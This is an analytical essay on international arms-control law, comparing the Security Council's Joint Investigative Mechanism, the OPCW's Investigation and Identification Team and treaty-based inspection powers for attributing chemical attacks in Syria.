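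For example, the International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A limited term allowed both sides to sign. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, by which time Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos thinks the United States would quite likely have stayed out of an agreement with no end date.

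The JIM seems to fit the pattern. Russia helped propose it, and the Security Council created it unanimously for one year. The Conference created the IIT, which has no end date, by 82 votes to 24. But this comparison is limited evidence, because by 2018 Russia had seen investigators blame its ally several times, and it objected to the OPCW doing this work for any length of time. There is no direct evidence that the one-year limit won Russia's vote in 2015, though it must have made the decision less risky.

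A deeper difference between coffee quotas and attribution is in the incentives that expiry creates. When a coffee agreement ran out, every exporter stood to lose from a collapse in prices, so each had a reason to return to the negotiations. But a state that expects an accusation gains when the investigator's mandate runs out, so it and its friends have a reason to hold out against renewal.

Koremenos's theory treats uncertainty and cheating as separate problems, and end dates help with uncertainty. Where states are tempted to cheat, she expects them to have a third party handle tasks such as settling disputes and setting punishments. In her sample, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements formally give an intergovernmental organisation a role in monitoring. An agreement can combine an end date with outside monitors, but her findings concern the length of whole agreements and do not show that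 the monitors should have to seek renewal.

A trial period is also useful only if states can learn from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) argues that a limited term is less valuable when there is more "noise", meaning variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause. Attribution is a noisy field. The JIM named a perpetrator in only six cases, and governments that read the same report disagreed about whether it showed competence or bias. Another year of findings might not have brought them closer to agreement.

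The same article uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its main example of states limiting a term because they were unsure how an agreement would work. The treaty's negotiators gave it an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could extend it, and in 1995 the parties made it permanent. An investigating body could likewise start with a fixed term and become a standing body if enough states were satisfied. This would require a voting rule that does not let one dissatisfied state block the change.

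*Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing institutions also affect the choice of term. The JIM could start with a one-year mandate partly because it could use the OPCW's existing inspectors, laboratory contacts and case files. It would be harder to assemble a competent team for a single year under a treaty without a permanent organisation.

### Binding the accused state to cooperate

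The Security Council can order a government to admit investigators, whether or not that government voted for them. The OPCW's Conference has no comparable power to impose new duties on a member. The Council's power is a serious advantage for an investigative body that needs flight records and access to airbases.

The record appears to support this. Syria gave the JIM access to logbooks, a pilot and Shayrat airbase, but later denied the IIT access. Legal force cannot fully explain the difference, because Syria still had a duty under resolution 2118 to admit OPCW personnel. Politics is a likelier reason. Russia had helped to design the JIM, and Syria could expect some protection in the Security Council, whereas both governments rejected the IIT from the start.

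Investigators may get better access when the accused state's ally has accepted their mandate. This favours a Security Council mandate, but the advantage depends on the ally's consent, which it can withdraw. Enforcement also depends on consent, because the Council must vote again to punish a government that ignores an order to cooperate, and a permanent member can veto that too.

The power to bind a state does not depend on an end date either, since the Security Council could create an investigating body that continues until the Council votes to close it. Britain, France and the United States could then each protect the investigators by vetoing any resolution to shut them down. Russia would have had good reason to reject such a design in 2015.

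### When an ally holds the veto

A renewable mandate is a much greater risk to an investigator when one state can block the renewal. In November 2017 Russia vetoed even a 30-day extension of the Joint Investigative Mechanism's mandate, which 12 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. Russia could end the mandate by blocking each extension until it expired, without having to persuade a majority that the mechanism's methods were bad or offer a replacement that others would accept.

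This undermines the argument from control, because the states that wanted to keep the JIM could not decide whether it continued. It also weakens the argument from correction. A veto can shut down a careful investigator as easily as a careless one, and a state with a veto has the most reason to use it when the evidence against its ally is strong.

Defenders of the Security Council's role can reply that a finding will achieve little if a permanent member rejects it. The Clingendael Spectator reports that some opponents of the IIT called its creation a "pyrrhic victory" because the gravest cases would go back to the UN General Assembly and the same deadlocked Security Council. Some also feared that a contentious team would endanger the FFM, which worked in Syria under an agreement with the government.

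But findings have had effects outside the Security Council. The Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 after the IIT's first report. Governments can impose their own sanctions, and the United States passed a law in 2019 targeting people it believed had enabled chemical attacks in Syria. Prosecutors can use the reports as background, although the Clingendael Spectator considers convictions based on them unlikely. The FFM continued to report on Syria after the IIT began work.

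A mandate with an end date but no veto over its renewal would keep more of the benefits. Suppose the Conference had created the IIT for two years and had to renew it by the usual two-thirds majority. Starting from the 2018 vote of 82 to 24, opponents would have needed to win over 12 of the team's supporters to end it. They might have managed that if the investigators had done poor work, and each renewal would have given governments a chance to demand improvements. But such a mandate would lack the Security Council's power to bind Syria, and it would not have answered Russia's objection that the OPCW should not name perpetrators at all.

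## The case for a permanent team created by majority vote

No single state can stop the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) from meeting. Any member can ask for a special session of the Conference, and if a third of the members support the request, the session normally must open within 30 days. On 29 May 2018, six months after the JIM's mandate lapsed, eleven governments, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the United States, used this rule to bring attribution to the OPCW.

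Russia had by then vetoed several Security Council attempts to restart attribution, as Sanders-Zakre (2018) recounts in *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. In March someone had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and in April a reported chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma had killed dozens of people. The request for a session needed 65 supporters and had them by early June. Some members preferred to wait for the regular session in November, which Anthony notes would have allowed more time to build a consensus.

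Opponents tried to change the British draft before the vote. The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists amendments from Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi, none of which won more than 23 votes. Russia and China dropped their own draft in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed.

### A mandate for one country, with no end date

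On 27 June 2018, the Conference passed decision C-SS-4/DEC.3, the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). Paragraph 10 orders the Secretariat to "put in place arrangements to identify the perpetrators" of chemical attacks in Syria by reporting everything that might be relevant to the origin of the weapons. The order covers past and future attacks, including four that the FFM had already confirmed: three at Ltamenah in March 2017 and one at Saraqib in February 2018.

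The Secretariat must report regularly on these investigations to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. It must also share its information with the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, which the UN General Assembly created in 2016 to prepare files for prosecuting crimes committed in Syria.

The Conference set no end date or review date for the IIT. A short term like the JIM's would have suited the task badly. The IIT began work in June 2019, so a one-year mandate running from the decision would have expired that same month. The team also has to wait for the FFM to report, and the FFM's final report on Douma appeared only in March 2019.

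Outside Syria the decision does much less. On the day the session opened, Reuters reported that the British proposal would have the OPCW's head set up a body to help attribute attacks anywhere in the world (The Moscow Times, 2018). Paragraph 19 of the adopted text affirms that the perpetrators should be identified whenever an attack takes place on a member's territory, and it praises the "added value" of an independent investigation by the Secretariat, but it does not instruct the Secretariat to do anything.

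Fernando Arias, who became Director-General a month after the vote and set up the IIT, told members in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that authority to identify perpetrators in any member state was "out of the question" in June 2018. The Conference or the Executive Council has to decide case by case whether to create a team for another country.

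Paragraph 20 provides a more limited option, under which a member investigating a possible chemical attack on its own territory can ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. This suits a case like Salisbury, where the government wants an answer, but it would have been useless in Syria, where the government that had to ask was also the main suspect. A government can also get the OPCW's technical help and still have no perpetrator named. In Ukraine, an OPCW team collected a grenade and other evidence concerning CS, a riot control agent. According to RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, the resulting report identified no potential perpetrator and did not decide whether anyone had used CS as a weapon.

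The eleven governments gained a permanent investigator that no veto could shut down, but its mandate covers only the one country where a large enough majority would accept it.

### How 82 votes were enough

The decision passed by 82 votes to 24. *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (Meier 2018, German Institute for International and Security Affairs) reports 26 abstentions. Another 20 of the 152 delegations at the session took no part in the vote. Russia complained afterwards that 111 of the OPCW's 193 members had not supported the decision. The figure is correct but has no legal effect.

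The CWC requires two thirds of the members "present and voting". *Germany works to strengthen the international response* (Talmon and Yadav, 2021), which examines the decision's legality, cites Rule 71 of the Conference's rules of procedure, which defines these as members who cast a valid vote for or against. There were 106 such members, so 71 votes would have been enough. The treaty's wording supports this way of counting. For the Executive Council, the drafters required two thirds of "all its members", so they knew how to make an abstention count against a proposal and chose not to do so for the Conference.

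The choice decided the outcome, since 82 votes would have failed under any of the stricter rules below.

| Whose votes or seats count towards the total | Total | Two thirds | Result with 82 in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members voting for or against (the actual rule) | 106 | 71 | Passes with 11 to spare |
| The same, plus those abstaining | 132 | 88 | Fails by 6 |
| All delegations at the session | 152 | 102 | Fails by 20 |
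| All members of the OPCW | 193 | 129 | Fails by 47 |

A second procedural question is whether the chair first deferred the vote for 24 hours to seek consensus, as the treaty requires. The session's official report records no deferral, although the session lasted about 35 hours, which was long enough for one. When the legal scholar Alexander Orakhelashvili asked the OPCW about this, its public affairs office replied only that members had followed all the rules. According to Talmon and Yadav, the OPCW's Legal Adviser later confirmed that the Conference had duly adopted the decision. That probably settles the question, though a record of what the chair did would have been better evidence.

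Some states that had supported attribution by the JIM did not vote to give the OPCW that role. Kazakhstan had voted in November 2017 to renew the JIM, and Uruguay had argued strongly for its work to continue, but in June 2018 Kazakhstan voted against the decision and Uruguay abstained. India, South Africa and the Philippines also voted against it.

After the decision passed, the same voting threshold made it hard to reverse. If all 46 delegations that cast no vote for or against in 2018 had later joined the 24 opponents in a motion to close the team, they would have had 70 votes out of 152 and would still have needed 32 of the original supporters to change sides.

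### Why supporters turned to the OPCW

The supporters' case began with the deadlock in the Security Council. In the decision's preamble, the Conference regrets that the JIM's mandate "has not been renewed", and Albania, Sweden, New Zealand and many others told the session that they wanted a new investigator for this reason. According to Meier, the OPCW would gather evidence independently of the Security Council so that no permanent member could veto the work. He also records that Western governments had declined to support Russian proposals for a mechanism with a mandate beyond Syria. Both sides had therefore rejected an investigator on the other's terms, although only Russia had vetoed the renewal of the existing one.

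A deadlock gives governments a motive to use another institution, but it does not give that institution any authority. The supporters therefore also had to explain why the OPCW should take on the task, and they gave two reasons.

One argument for a permanent team was that the ban on chemical weapons was losing its force. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission was still confirming attacks, but after the Joint Investigative Mechanism closed, no international body could officially say who was responsible. Ahmet Üzümcü, then Director-General, called this a "major gap". Germany thought the lack of a neutral investigator helped perpetrators deny responsibility and spread false information. Cannock writes in *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW* that Amnesty International welcomed the new mechanism.

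Arias has since stressed how widely members shared the underlying principle. In April 2015, at Ieper in Belgium, they unanimously supported a declaration that marked the centenary of the first large-scale chemical attack and called for holding perpetrators to account. But that agreement left open who may name the culprit, and members split on that question three years later.

It was also unclear how much naming those responsible would achieve. Syria and Russia had rejected the JIM's findings, and Meier doubted that the threat of exposure would change Syria's behaviour. He cited the American political scientist Fred Iklé's 1961 question about arms control, "After detection – what?", and noted that enforcement still lay with the blocked Security Council. Attribution could also have consequences that some supporters would not want. The United States had bombed Syria in April 2017, and again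 with Britain and France a year later, each time before any international investigator had said who carried out the attack that prompted the strikes. An OPCW finding could give such strikes a justification they had lacked, and Meier expected it to increase the pressure on Germany to take part.

Supporters also argued that the OPCW was competent to do the work. Nearly half of its roughly 450 employees worked in departments dealing with verification, and it had a worldwide network of certified laboratories. The American delegate said that the OPCW had done this work for the JIM and could do it again for itself.

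This argument is convincing for the chemistry, but attribution needs other skills too. At Khan Shaykhun, laboratories could link the sarin to Syria's stockpile, but investigators relied on explosives experts, flight logs and witnesses to make the case that an aircraft had dropped it. The OPCW had to add investigators with those skills to the inspectors it already employed.

Meier also worried that the new task would draw the Secretariat into politics. Technical staff who name a perpetrator come much closer to making the judgement that the treaty leaves to governments. Officials had already come under pressure. In 2002 the United States forced out the OPCW's first Director-General, José Bustani, because it feared that inspections in Iraq would weaken its case for war, and in 2017 Edmond Mulet complained of heavy political pressure on the JIM.

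Germany's minister of state, Niels Annen, answered by separating the two roles. He told the session that the Secretariat would investigate and report, and that other institutions would hold the perpetrators to account. On paper, the decision follows this division. Members could learn only by trying it whether the Secretariat's reputation could withstand the work, and because they set no end date, they had no fixed occasion to review the question.

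### Whether the OPCW may investigate use

A majority can follow every voting rule and still act ultra vires, which means beyond the organisation's legal powers. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said this in 1996 when it refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons.

Orakhelashvili (2020) argues in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* that this happened in June 2018. If he is right, members have no duty to cooperate with the IIT, accept its findings or pay for it. Talmon and Yadav defend the decision. *Identifying the Perpetrators of Chemical Attacks in Syria* (Sossai, 2019) also considers the legal basis for this reading of the treaty. Germany, one of the decision's main backers, insisted that it was lawful but never explained why.

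Orakhelashvili accepts that the treaty describes the OPCW's tasks broadly and that attribution may not fall entirely outside them, but he objects that none of the OPCW's specific powers covers it. He argues that verification checks whether a state has told the truth about the weapons it possesses, whereas attribution concerns what a state did in a particular conflict. Attribution also assumes that the state had the weapon, which he says verification should establish first.

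This is the weakest part of his case. The treaty bans use as well as possession, and one part of its verification annex covers investigations of alleged use. The *Article-by-Article Analysis*, an American commentary on the treaty, explains that the annexes are as binding as the articles. Also, not every finding about use presupposes a secret stockpile. Chlorine has many lawful industrial uses, so investigators can ask who dropped a cylinder of it without first proving that anyone hid chlorine from the OPCW.

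He also says the OPCW did not consider attribution essential in earlier cases of massive chemical use, citing Iraq in the early 1990s. The treaty entered into force only in 1997, so the example does not support his claim.

The best text for supporters was paragraph 26 of Part XI(D) of the annex, which requires inspectors to report any information that might identify a weapon's origin. The Conference cited this paragraph in the preamble of its decision and used the same idea in paragraph 10 of the decision, which tells the Secretariat to identify perpetrators by reporting on the weapons' origin.

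Paragraph 26 helps, but it cannot support the mandate alone. Part XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention governs investigations that begin under Article IX, on challenge inspections and consultations, or Article X, on assistance to members. The FFM did not begin under either article; the Director-General set it up. Tracing a weapon's origin also does not necessarily identify who used it. The JIM traced an ingredient of the Khan Shaykhun sarin to Syria but warned that this did not establish who had released it. Paragraph 26 shows only that the drafters expected the OPCW's inspectors to handle evidence about attribution.

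### Implied powers and the *Certain Expenses* opinion

The Conference's own powers are a firmer foundation. Under Article VIII(19) of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can decide on any matter related to the treaty that a member raises, and under Article VIII(20) it must review compliance and promote the treaty's purpose. Under another clause, it must take the measures needed to ensure compliance, including suspending a member's rights under Article XII. Talmon and Yadav argue that the Conference cannot do any of this effectively after a chemical attack unless it has a way to find out who was responsible.

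This is an argument from implied powers, the idea that an organisation may do things its founding treaty does not mention if its stated tasks require them. The leading authority is the ICJ's 1962 advisory opinion, *Certain Expenses of the United Nations*. Some UN members had refused to pay for peacekeeping operations, which the UN Charter does not mention. The Court held that the costs were expenses of the organisation. It reasoned that a UN action appropriate to one of the organisation's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers.

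Orakhelashvili reads the opinion more narrowly. In his view, an organ may take on an unlisted activity only if the treaty expressly allows it that kind of activity. Peacekeeping qualified because the Charter gives the General Assembly and the Security Council powers to settle disputes peacefully. He explains the ICJ's 1954 approval of the UN's staff tribunal in the same way, since disputes between the UN and its employees were inevitable and somebody had to decide them. Attributing an attack to a member state, he says, has no comparable basis in the CWC.

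The decision appears to pass even this narrower test. The treaty expressly requires the Conference to review compliance with a ban on using chemical weapons, and finding out who used them is an ordinary part of that review. The Conference also had reason to want a team of its own, because governments distrust each other's intelligence, which is why international inspectors exist, and the UN's own investigative body had closed by 2018. This answers an opponent who could object that the team is convenient rather than necessary because the Conference might rely on national intelligence or UN reports.

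The 1996 case about the World Health Organization does not change this. The ICJ held that a specialised agency has powers only in its own field, and that the legality of using nuclear weapons was outside the field of health. The use of chemical weapons, by contrast, is the subject of the CWC.

Russia also claimed that the decision imposed duties members had never accepted, which only an amendment could do, and an amendment fails if a single member votes against it. But paragraph 10 is an order to the Secretariat and gives Syria no new duty to open its airbases or answer questions. The only additional burden on members is their share of the cost.

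### What the Conference may give the Secretariat to do

Orakhelashvili's most substantial argument is that attribution falls outside the Secretariat's role, which he regards as preparing, assisting and advising. He allows that the Conference might arguably set up an attribution body of its own, since Article VIII(21)(f) lets it create subsidiary organs, but it gave the job to the Secretariat instead. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that Iran made a similar argument to the session, saying that the treaty had given neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat the right to attribute responsibility.

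Article VIII(37) lists the Secretariat's duties to assist the other organs and carry out verification, then adds the tasks that the treaty gives the Secretariat elsewhere and, separately, any functions "delegated to it" by the Conference or the Executive Council. Orakhelashvili quotes the clause but doubts that the Conference can use it for tasks the treaty does not foresee. That reading is difficult to reconcile with the text, because the words about delegation would add very little if the delegated functions had to be in the treaty already.

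The Conference cannot delegate a power it does not have, so it can use Article VIII(37) to decide who carries out the work only if Articles VIII(19) and (20) place that work within its powers. For the same reason, Article VIII(37) would probably not allow the Conference to delegate the final decision that a member has broken the treaty, at least not without a clearer basis in the text. The June decision avoids this problem because paragraph 11 leaves questions of compliance with the Executive Council.

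Orakhelashvili also relies on Article VIII(40), which obliges the Secretariat to inform the Executive Council of doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve. He says the decision sends such matters back to the Secretariat. But the IIT reports its findings to the Executive Council, as the article requires for unresolved doubts.

His wider claim is that the decision upset the balance between the OPCW's organs. The treaty does separate their roles, with what Trapp calls a "clear delineation." Talmon and Yadav answer that identifying a perpetrator is a technical service, and that governments still decide on responsibility and penalties. That distinction is sound in law but weaker in practice, because once investigators report that a member's own air force dropped sarin, the Executive Council has very little left to decide about whether that member used chemical weapons.

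Even so, a change in the balance does not by itself make a decision unlawful. Article VIII(19) puts the Conference above the other two organs and lets it consider matters "relating to the powers and functions" of both. The treaty therefore allows the Conference to adjust the Secretariat's role, as it did here.

The complaint is stronger as a criticism of the mandate's design. Orakhelashvili calls the decision a blank cheque because the Conference set no rules for controlling the team. He asks what would happen if a finding were wrong and members could not assemble two thirds of the votes to say so. The finding would stand, which is a drawback of a mandate that continues by default. India had raised a similar concern about the Director-General's powers.

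Governments have some control over the team. The Secretariat reports on its progress at every regular session of the Executive Council, the Conference votes on the budget, and the OPCW imposes no penalty after a finding until governments vote for one. But none of these controls tests whether the investigators' reasoning is correct. Anthony describes the mandate's language as vague, and the Conference did not define its main term, "perpetrators". The IIT had to work out its own definition, which covered everyone directly or indirectly involved in using the weapons, and it noted that it could not establish criminal guilt. The Conference could have supplied a definition, a standard of proof and a procedure for challenging findings without setting an end date for the team.

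### The Security Council's role and the cost of the team

Orakhelashvili disagrees with Russia, which counts attribution as part of coercion. He agrees that only the Security Council may take enforcement measures under the UN Charter, but accepts that a mechanism for establishing liability is not enforcement. The OPCW could therefore take on attribution without infringing the Council's exclusive power.

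He objects instead that the OPCW lacks the Security Council's power to order governments to admit investigators. He contrasts the OPCW's decision with the General Assembly's more cautious one in 2016. The Assembly cannot bind states either, so it created a body that only collects evidence and prepares files for courts.

The lack of compulsory powers seriously limits what a team can discover in practice, but it does not bar the team from existing. The General Assembly's body, for example, investigates without any power to enter Syria. The IIT goes further by naming those it believes responsible, but it cannot prosecute or punish them.

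The Russian Foreign Ministry also complained that the Conference had no right to assess the work of the JIM, which the OPCW had neither created nor controlled. In paragraph 6, the Conference did condemn the attacks that the JIM had attributed to Syria. But deleting that paragraph would not affect the IIT, whose mandate excludes the cases on which the JIM reported.

The dispute over money involves *Certain Expenses*, an opinion in which the ICJ said that the cost of an action may still be an expense of the UN even if the wrong UN organ authorised it. Orakhelashvili gives two reasons why this does not support the IIT. First, the UN's principal organs are equal in rank, whereas the OPCW's form a hierarchy, so he thinks authorisation by the wrong organ matters more in the OPCW. Second, the General Assembly had approved the peacekeeping money for each operation, whereas he sees the OPCW's Secretariat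 as free to spend.

The second reason does not match what happened, because the Conference itself adopted a budget that covered the team in November 2018, as Orakhelashvili acknowledges in a footnote. The first reason could as easily support the opposite conclusion, because in a hierarchy the highest organ has a better claim to assign work to a lower one. He also cites Judge Spender's separate opinion of 1962, which said that an organisation cannot enlarge its powers simply by exercising them. That was one judge's view, but it is a fair warning against treating the IIT's years of work as proof that its mandate is lawful.

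The decision seems to have been within the Conference's powers. The voting rules, the Conference's duty to review compliance and the delegation clause together support this conclusion, and paragraph 26 adds some support. The argument is least certain where it describes attribution as mere assistance to governments, because that description becomes harder to defend the more directly investigators accuse a state in a report.

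No court has ruled on whether the decision was consistent with the treaty. In November 2018 Russia and China proposed a working group to examine how the Secretariat was carrying out the decision, and wanted specialists in international law to consider the legal question. The Conference rejected the proposal by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. The majority had good reason to suspect a delaying tactic, but a vote could not settle whether the majority had exceeded its powers, and Russia was still claiming in 2025 that it had.

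The decision's defenders also saw a drawback in passing it by majority vote. Talmon and Yadav write that a majority found "dormant" possibilities in the treaty and used them against the express will of a minority. They consider this legal, but warn that it deepens the division between groups of states and could eventually endanger treaties as a means of cooperation. OPCW members had usually decided by consensus, and according to Meier they had never before made such a radical change to the organisation's procedures by majority vote. States negotiating later treaties now know that a two-thirds majority can find new powers in a general clause, and those that fear being outvoted may insist on narrower clauses or a veto before they sign.

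## The case for writing the investigating power into the treaty

If the CWC had explicitly given inspectors the power to identify perpetrators, most of the legal dispute over the IIT could not have arisen. Syria would have accepted that power when it joined the treaty in 2013. Russia could not have called it ultra vires, and no member could have denied a duty to cooperate with the investigators or pay for them. Opponents would also have found the power much harder to remove than the mandate of the JIM or the IIT.

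### What members accept when they join

Governments usually negotiate a treaty before they know whom its inspectors will accuse. In June 2018 every delegation knew that the new team's main suspect would be Syria, so a vote on the team was also a vote on Syria. Drafters of a new treaty cannot be sure whether they will later make an accusation or face one, so they have a reason to want a fair procedure. That reason is weaker for a government with a secret weapons programme, which knows what inspectors would find.

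A treaty that grants the investigating power can also oblige members to pay for investigations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, members share the cost of inspections, and a member that owes two years of contributions or more loses its vote.

Even so, a legal duty does not guarantee payment. Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A Jerusalem Post opinion piece, *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat*, urges the American government to pay its delayed dues. Treaty text prevents a government from arguing that the spending is unlawful, but it can still pay late.

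Article XII of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" they need for their work. But Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that this right's legal effect depends on a separate safeguards agreement between the IAEA and the state concerned. A country does not open its nuclear sites to inspection just by joining the IAEA. The CWC imposes the duty more directly, because its members agree in the treaty itself to admit inspectors when another member requests a challenge inspection.

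### How inspections under the CWC start and stop

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* allows a member to request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. The member sends its request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, starts preparations and gives the target state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives at the border.

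Only the Executive Council can call off the inspection, and it must do so within 12 hours. It can do this only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping the inspection takes 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members don't vote to stop it. The Council's discussions must not delay the inspection team.

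The inspected state can still shield sensitive installations unrelated to the treaty and propose alternatives to full access. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, and the inspectors must report how well it cooperated.

A second entrenched power covers attacks that have already happened. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part XI Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, a member can request an investigation through the challenge procedure, in which case the Executive Council has the same 12 hours to stop it. An investigation can also begin under Article X, which lets members ask for help against chemical weapons.

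Part XI itself gives no organ a vote to halt an investigation. If the team has not left within 24 hours of the request, the Director-General must explain the delay to the Executive Council. The final report is due 30 days after the team returns. For comparison, the FFM's report on Khan Shaykhun reached the Security Council almost three months after the attack.

The state that controls the territory can still obstruct the work, because the Director-General has to arrange the team's safe reception with the governments concerned. For attacks in territory that no member controls, Part XI requires the OPCW to cooperate closely with the UN Secretary-General and, if asked, to put its resources at the Secretary-General's disposal. Rebels held both Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah, so even with this power written into the treaty, investigators might have ended up working through the United Nations again,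 though through the Secretary-General's office and not the Security Council.

Writing a power into the text does not settle every argument about it. The CWC's negotiators disagreed about who decides that a state is in breach, and the clause on challenge inspections directs the Executive Council only to "address any concerns" about whether non-compliance occurred. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article by a participant in the treaty's negotiations, quotes an American government analysis that calls this wording a "compromise".

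### Nuclear inspectors and the duty to report

A challenge inspection needs a government willing to accuse another one, but the IAEA's inspectors can raise a problem themselves in the course of their regular work. Article XII.C of the Statute requires them to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body. If the Board finds non-compliance, it must call on the state to correct the problem and must report the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

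No state can block the inspectors' report before it reaches the Board. The Board decides by a simple majority of the members present and voting, so a single government cannot stop a finding there, though a majority can decline to make one. If the Board refers a case to the Security Council, any penalty the Council might impose is subject to the veto.

The standard safeguards agreement also makes it risky for a state to shut inspectors out. The Board can report a state if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", meaning it cannot rule out the use of nuclear material for weapons. Carlson argues that the negotiators chose this wording because they doubted inspectors would ever find conclusive proof. The Board must still give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance, but a state that refuses to cooperate can be in breach for that reason alone. The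 IIT had no comparable rule when Syria kept it out of the country.

By Carlson's count, the Board has reported six countries for non-compliance: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. It did not find South Korea non-compliant in 2004, or Egypt between 2005 and 2008, although both had failed to declare nuclear material or activities and the Board considered the breaches very serious.

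The Board can have good reasons for such restraint. Carlson points to poor training and weak regulation in both countries, which could explain the failures even if neither country planned to build a weapon. But the IAEA has never agreed on a definition of non-compliance, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Board applied the same standard to each country. The Statute guarantees that the inspectors' report reaches the Board, but it leaves the governments on the Board a great deal of discretion in handling it.

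### Changing the text once a treaty is in force

Adding a power to an existing treaty is much harder than including it at the start. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, any member can propose an amendment, but only an Amendment Conference can consider it. That conference meets if at least a third of the members support further consideration. The amendment passes only if a majority of all members vote for it and none vote against it.

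Every state that voted for the amendment must then ratify it. Thirty days after the last of them ratifies, the amendment binds all members, including those that abstained or were absent. One slow parliament among the supporters could therefore delay it for everyone.

The governments that wanted attribution in 2018 could probably have convened an Amendment Conference, which needs as many supporters as the special session they called, but they could not have won the vote. An amendment needed 97 votes in favour and none against, so Syria alone could have blocked it. At the special session, 82 states voted for attribution and 24 voted against.

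The treaty has an easier procedure for changes to its annexes that concern only administrative or technical matters. If the Executive Council recommends such a change and no member objects within 90 days, it is approved. If a member objects, the Conference decides the matter, including whether the change really is administrative or technical, by its ordinary rule for questions of substance. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, includes a paragraph that members added to the verification annex this way in 1999.

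Part XI is in that annex, and the treaty does not exclude it from the easier procedure. The 2018 majority therefore had enough votes to add attribution to Part XI, if it was willing to call this a technical change. That would have been hard to defend, because accusing a government of a chemical attack is hardly an administrative matter. Opponents would have had a better ultra vires argument than the one they make against the IIT.

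The negotiators gave challenge inspections more protection by excluding Part X, which contains the detailed rules for them, from the easier procedure. Weakening Part X therefore requires a full amendment, which any one member can block by voting no.

Other treaties are easier to amend. An amendment to the IAEA Statute needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting, then acceptance by two thirds of all members. Under this rule, the OPCW's 2018 vote of 82 to 24 would have passed the first stage, but the second would have required acceptance by far more states than had voted in favour. The Statute also lets a member leave the IAEA if it objects to an amendment, so a new power may end up not applying to a state that opposed it.

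The best time to write the investigating power into a treaty is during the original negotiations, though states can refuse it then too. The CWC's negotiators stopped short of attribution in Part XI, and a stronger clause might have kept out some of the states that are now members. Supporters have to weigh the benefit of a power that binds every member against the risk that fewer states will join.

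### A power that no member has used

By July 2025, members had not used either of the CWC's entrenched powers. According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), they had asked for other kinds of mission instead, and the OPCW had carried out these missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

States have been reluctant to request inspections even when they suspected violations. In the treaty's first years the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it, but never asked for an inspection. The case for requesting one was even clearer during the Syrian war. A week after the attack on Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection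 Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

One of the targets was a research centre at Barzah, near Damascus. The Executive Council had ordered inspections there twice a year, and the two most recent had found nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Greengarden notes, however, that Syria had plenty of time to prepare for the first of these visits. The OPCW announced it on 19 January 2017, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. The team arrived on 25 February and did not inspect every area.

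A challenge inspection would have cut the official notice from weeks to as little as 12 hours. It might not have shortened the actual delay, since Syria could have cited security again. But a refusal would have broken an explicit treaty duty, and the inspectors would have had to record it. The three governments gave up the chance of getting that evidence when they bombed the site.

Parts of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention help to explain why states hold back from requesting inspections. A government that requests one has to make a formal accusation and provide the information behind it, which may come from secret intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the Executive Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and an accuser that did may have to pay some of the costs. These rules discourage frivolous requests, but they also make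 an honest mistake risky. An ad hoc mission lets a government seek an investigation without taking the same risks.

Many members have also neglected practical duties in the treaty's verification annex that a rapid inspection depends on. By the end of May 2025, according to the OPCW, 51 of the 193 members had not named entry points for inspection teams. About a quarter had not met the requirement on two-year visas for inspectors, and 107 had provided no information about the radio frequencies that a team could use. Governments have had little reason to fill these gaps because no member has requested an inspection that would expose them.

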